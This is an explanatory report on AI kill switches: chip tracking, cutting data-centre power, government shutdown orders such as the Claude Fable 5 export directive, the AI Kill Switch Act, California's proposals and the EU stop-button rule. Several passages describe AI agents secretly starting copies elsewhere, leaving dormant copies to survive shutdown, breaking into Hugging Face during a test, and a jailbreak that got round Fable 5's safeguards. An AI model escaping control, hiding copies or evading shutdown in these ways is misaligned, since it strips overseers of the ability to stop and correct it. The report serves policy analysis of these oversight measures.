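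The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not comment. However, its decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory abroad suggests it considers some form of tracking practical.

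In November 2026, lawmakers pushed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence act, along with other bills that restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The last committee chairman whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Chip Security Act and two of the other bills had changed little by then. In early December, Congress had not yet passed the defence act, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act was likely to become law.

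### Cutting the power

Cutting the power stops any chip, including one with no licence module or monitor. However, operators can rarely cut power to a single AI chip, so they usually have to shut down at least a whole server, including its other chips.

| What the operator cuts | Speed | Effect on other users | Chance of missing a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip or server | Seconds, by remote command | Small | High, because other copies continue and software may restart the lost one elsewhere |
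| One rack | Seconds, by remote command or a circuit breaker | Everyone using that rack loses their work | Lower, if the operator knows which racks hold the copies |
| A whole data centre | Seconds with a working emergency switch; much longer if staff have to shut down each backup supply | Every customer loses service, perhaps for days | Lowest within the building, but unchanged for other sites |

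For example, suppose each copy of a model needs eight chips, a rack holds 72 chips, and a data centre has 1,000 racks. An operator running 180 copies needs 20 racks. Cutting the power to those racks stops all 180 copies and shuts down only 2% of the data centre. If an agent has secretly started another copy in a different rack, that copy keeps running. Cutting the power to the whole building would stop it too, but would also shut down the other 980 racks, and would still miss any copy in a different building.

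Cutting the public electricity supply to a data centre may not stop the machines at first, because batteries and generators take over automatically. Staff have to disconnect those as well. A sudden loss of power also erases the machines' working memory, including evidence of what the agent was doing, but the model's weights remain on disk.

Since 2025, researchers have begun to plan for an AI system that nobody controls any more. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidents, such as many automated systems interacting too quickly for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system deliberately resists control. For accidents he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, because the trouble ends once the systems are disconnected from each other. A system that resists would adapt to each measure, so he proposes a planned escalation:

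- **Least severe.** Operators increase monitoring, isolate particular systems and use other AI systems against the one at fault.
- **More severe.** Governments divide or shut down networks and deny the system computing power.
- **Most severe.** Governments shut down electricity and industrial production, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Gruetzemacher warns that the last step could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. He also cites a 2025 analysis by Vermeer at the research organisation RAND that considered a global internet shutdown, specialised AI tools, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would disable electronics over a wide area. None of these is like a switch that someone could press on suspicion alone. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, head of the security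 company Evoke Security, made a similar point about AI kill switches in general, comparing them to shutting down the internet worldwide.

Gruetzemacher therefore focuses largely on making shutdowns less harmful. Leaders can order a shutdown sooner, and with less fear of being wrong, if their country has reserves of food and medicine and a power grid that keeps working when it loses one part. This seems right, and such reserves would also help in other disasters. But he leaves out detection, which took longer than stopping in both of the July 2026 incidents.

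He also distinguishes containing a system from eliminating it. A hostile system might have left inactive copies on many scattered devices, which would survive a power cut because they aren't running. If staff restore the power before finding them, the copies can start again.

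## Government orders to stop an AI system: Claude Fable 5 and the AI Kill Switch Act

A government that cannot shut down an AI system itself can order the company that runs it to do so. On 12 June 2026, the United States government imposed export controls on two models made by the American company Anthropic, and by that night no customer could use either. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

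Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the order. They shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable, the public version, blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack.

### A phone call and a deadline

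Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources add that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

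The accounts of Friday come from people on opposite sides of the dispute:

| Time on 12 June (Eastern) | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An administration official |
| 1 p.m. | The government calls and gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control directive | Anthropic |
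| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Press reports |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The official described long talks that failed, while the Anthropic source said the government gave no details of the threat. They may also disagree about the demand, because Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. OraCore's *A 90-minute takedown turns AI ops into crisis* quotes the New York Times as saying the deadline was "less than 90 minutes".

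A ninety-minute deadline from the 1 p.m. call would have passed at 2:30 p.m. Whatever its exact terms, the models stayed online for more than seven hours after that. Anthropic did not withdraw them until a little over four and a half hours after it received the written directive.

### Why an export rule cut off every user

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department administers export controls, wrote in the directive that Anthropic needed government approval before making the models available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. The directive did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off. Breaking the rule could bring criminal and civil penalties.

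The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because the government treats giving them controlled technology as a "deemed export", so some of Anthropic's own employees lost access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Herrera and Nolan explain that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it could not cut off only foreign nationals. An order that was fairly narrow on paper therefore led to a complete shutdown of both models. The company's other models stayed available.

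The directive's legal basis is also in doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Lutnick relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly available AI systems, and users of Fable 5 received only its answers over the internet, not the model itself. American courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider checking the nationality of AI users.

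### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws the model found were minor and already known.

Anthropic's later and fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), slightly weakens its first description by adding that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company tested eight other models on that task, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If this is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took away very little that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, head of the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. But Anthropic had given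 her the report, and neither the government nor Amazon has published its own technical case.

Officials may have had other reasons. The administration and Anthropic were already fighting over military use of the company's models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had also given Mythos access to about 50 organisations that were not on the government's approved list of 111. The administration suspected one of them of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself.

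### How Fable 5 returned

The public had no access to Fable 5 for more than 18 days. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks certain requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computers, a use that Anthropic and Moussouris had wanted to protect.

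Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Congress has not passed a law requiring such approval for AI models in general. One person told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official confirmed that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

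### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, which would create a power to order shutdowns that does not depend on export law. The text discussed below is the draft on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

The draft covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The rules apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

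The revenue test could exclude the newest models. If a company releases a model in June 2026 and earns $2 billion from it by December, the rules, read literally, would not apply to the company until January 2027, because the model earned nothing in 2025. By then the company may have replaced that model with another that also has no revenue from the year before. Fable 5 would have been outside the rules when the government acted. The test could instead be read as covering the combined revenue from all of a company's large models, which seems closer to what Lieu and Moran intended. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle this, because the draft requires it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards.

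A company covered by the rules would have to be able to stop the model from producing answers, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to an earlier version.

The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

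- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

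An emergency order would work as follows:

1. DHS consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. It orders action in proportion to the incident, from a slowdown to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, keeps the model's weights and records, tells its users as far as practicable, and confirms to DHS that it has complied.
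4. DHS checks this by an audit, an inspection or a review of the company's data, and reports to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. DHS would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The draft does not specify when an order ends.

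Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. A company earning $20 billion a year from a model earns about $55 million from it each day, so the larger penalty might not be enough to make it switch the model off. DHS would also have to give the company notice and a hearing before imposing the penalty. In an emergency, the government's power to ask a court to enforce the rules would probably be more useful.

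Fable 5 probably would not have met the conditions for an emergency order even if the revenue test had covered it. Amazon's researchers got the model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, but it was doing what its users asked, not pursuing a goal of its own. The government could have argued that the model had gone against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the draft lists as an example of loss of control. Lieu and Moran nevertheless mentioned the Fable 5 episode when they introduced the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

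### Would the Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The breach is very unlikely to have prompted the draft, which is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two provisions that might exclude the breach. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a structured test. The Act applies to systems that a company offers to others, but the model mainly responsible had not been released.

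A court could reasonably decide either way on whether the testing exclusion covers the breach. *Red-teaming* means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses, and the draft defines it as testing "in a controlled environment". Agents that are breaking into another company's servers have left any controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the breach happened outside the test. The purpose of the exclusion supports this argument, since companies should be free to provoke bad behaviour in a simulation without having to report every instance. However, OpenAI could argue that the breach falls under the words "or other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define. They must cover some tests that don't qualify as red-teaming, perhaps including tests without a controlled environment.

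The requirement that a company offer the system to others is the stronger obstacle. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue, so it would not have brought OpenAI under the rules. The agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which might do so, but only if that model passed the revenue test. On the plainest reading of the text, Broadband Breakfast's suspicion is right, mainly because the first model was unreleased and only partly because of the revenue test.

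Lieu and Moran could fix both problems with a few words that count any effect on an outsider's computers as outside the test and cover models that a company uses only internally. The second change is important because a developer usually runs a new model internally before selling it, often with fewer safeguards.

Even a corrected Act would not have prevented the breach. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, so its report would have been due 15 days later, on 4 August. Counting from the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the break-in. DHS could not have ordered OpenAI to stop before anyone knew that the agents were OpenAI's, and by then OpenAI had already stopped the test. An order might still have helped with the copies of the models that OpenAI was finding until 29 July.

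### The AI Emergency Button Act

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler rule that would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch, and the government could not order the company to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

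On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, though this did not defeat the bill. He objected that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

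A cost threshold like the one in H.R. 9917 would largely address Paul's reasonable concern about scope. A more serious weakness is that the company that controls the switch may not want to use it. Knight Capital's staff could have disconnected their trading software at any time but hesitated for 45 minutes.

### California's recommendations

In 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely. On 18 September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, he signed an executive order that revived the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) explains that the order does not itself require a kill switch. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight,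 Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that an independent organisation would regularly verify that the switch works. Newsom said that a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to".

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends a power that differs from the one in H.R. 9917 in several ways. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency, officials could order a model stopped if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Unlike DHS, they would not have to wait for an incident. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that was sufficient and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

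According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and require large developers to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. CalMatters says the shutdown power is meant for companies that refuse to act. With a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI might have had to report the 27 June alert by 29 June, almost two weeks before the break-in. But its on-call staff had decided they did not need to stop the run, so they might not have considered the alert reportable either.

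California's legislators have to pass a law before any of this takes effect, and they can introduce bills from 7 December. Congress could restrict what they pass. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet published the new text.

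### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) already requires a way to stop some AI systems. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and, where appropriate, interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state.

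The last condition is useful because stopping a machine at the wrong moment can be dangerous, as with software that controls a patient's breathing. Article 14 leaves the decision to people who are already watching the system, which avoids much of the delay of a government order. But those people can stop only their own system. If an employer stops a hiring program built on a general-purpose model, the model keeps running for everyone else.

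The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

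| Measure | Who decides to stop the system | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | DHS, by order to the company | In the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | One senator blocked fast passage on 16 September 2026 |
| California's recommendations | State officials, subject to review by a court | Published in November 2026; legislators have not acted on them |
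| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | The people overseeing the system | In law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Lieu wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 before its term ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and he will have to introduce it again. The bill may have a better chance then, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus in November and their party takes control of the House in January. In September, Semafor described a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the only one likely to have a chance before 2027.

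### Finding the right switch

An order has to go to somebody who can carry it out. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the possible places for a shutdown into "intervention levels", from chips and buildings up to software and communications. Each level's owner has technical control over it, but may not be the company that developed the AI system. The owner can usually choose a narrow or a broad action.

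The table applies this scheme to a model that a company offers over the internet. Feldgoise and colleagues give the examples for networks and data centres, and the others follow the same pattern.

| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Suspend one account | Withdraw the model from everyone |
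| Harness | The person or company running the agent | End one agent | Block every agent that uses the harness |
| Network | Internet providers and network operators | Block one address | Disconnect many addresses |
| Chips and data centres | The data centre's operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole data centre |

How an AI system should be stopped depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can close the account without affecting other users. If an agent has escaped from a test without its developer's knowledge, stopping it may require broader and more disruptive action by several system owners at once.

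Feldgoise and colleagues say that before giving an order, officials have to find out where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive sufficient action would be, who can take that action and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. In the Hugging Face break-in, the source was not identified until a week after the break-in ended. With Fable 5, officials knew the source from the start, because they were objecting to a product that Anthropic ran on servers it could control. But they did not choose the least disruptive action, since export controls affected far more people than the problem required.

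H.R. 9917 would let DHS give orders only to companies that meet the bill's tests. These might include a cloud company that earns enough from reselling a model, but not an internet provider or the owner of a computer where an escaped agent is running. The bill therefore fits a case like Fable 5 much better than an escape, although Lieu argued for it by warning of systems that "go rogue".

### Would a power to order shutdowns help?

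Supporters argue that nobody should have to depend on a company's goodwill in an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law guarantees that the developers of the most powerful models can shut one down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Fable 5 case gives the supporters' argument some support. If the administration official's account is right, hours of persuasion failed on 12 June, but a written order with penalties worked that evening.

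The government had no proper law for stopping an AI system, so it used an available export rule, which cut off allies, American users and some of Anthropic's own staff. Under a law like H.R. 9917, officials could have ordered a change to one of the model's abilities if the case met the law's conditions. Anthropic objected to the government's order but agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is fair, clear and based on technical facts.

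But most of the time in both July 2026 test incidents went on noticing the problem and working out its cause, and neither lasted longer because a company refused to stop. A government department that learns of an incident from a company's report will also usually know less than the company. A duty to maintain a working shutdown would probably have helped more than the power to order one. OpenAI was still finding copies ten days after its alert, and a company that has to demonstrate a complete shutdown has to know where its copies are. California's recommendations are better than H.R. 9917 in this respect, because they call for a demonstration before anything goes wrong.

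The most obvious drawback of ordering a model stopped is the disruption to its users. Users of Fable 5 could switch to Anthropic's other models, which limited the disruption. A model that hospitals or banks had built into their systems would be harder to replace within an evening. H.R. 9917 directs DHS to take critical infrastructure into account and to consider moving users to an earlier version of a model. That would work only if the earlier version was still running and customers had tested their systems with it.

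The objection about misuse is harder to answer. Fable 5's withdrawal began with a report from another company, and the administration that ordered it was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had no quick way to test whether the order was political, though these facts don't prove that it was. H.R. 9917 would improve on this by requiring a specific kind of incident, consultation with other officials and a report to Congress. However, DHS would still judge the first appeal against its own order, and the order would have no expiry date. The California proposal offers better protection because a court could suspend the order and officials would have to withdraw it once the danger had passed. A company may also become slower to report if it expects a shutdown to follow every report.

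A government can give orders only to companies within its jurisdiction. One of the eight models that reproduced the Fable 5 demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company, and Lutnick's directive did not affect it. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to attack a test machine with ransomware, and that criminals don't care about export rules. A shutdown order also does little to stop a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. H.R. 9917 directs DHS to consider how companies release their weights when it decides what to cover, but the rules may not cover a developer that publishes its weights and runs no service.
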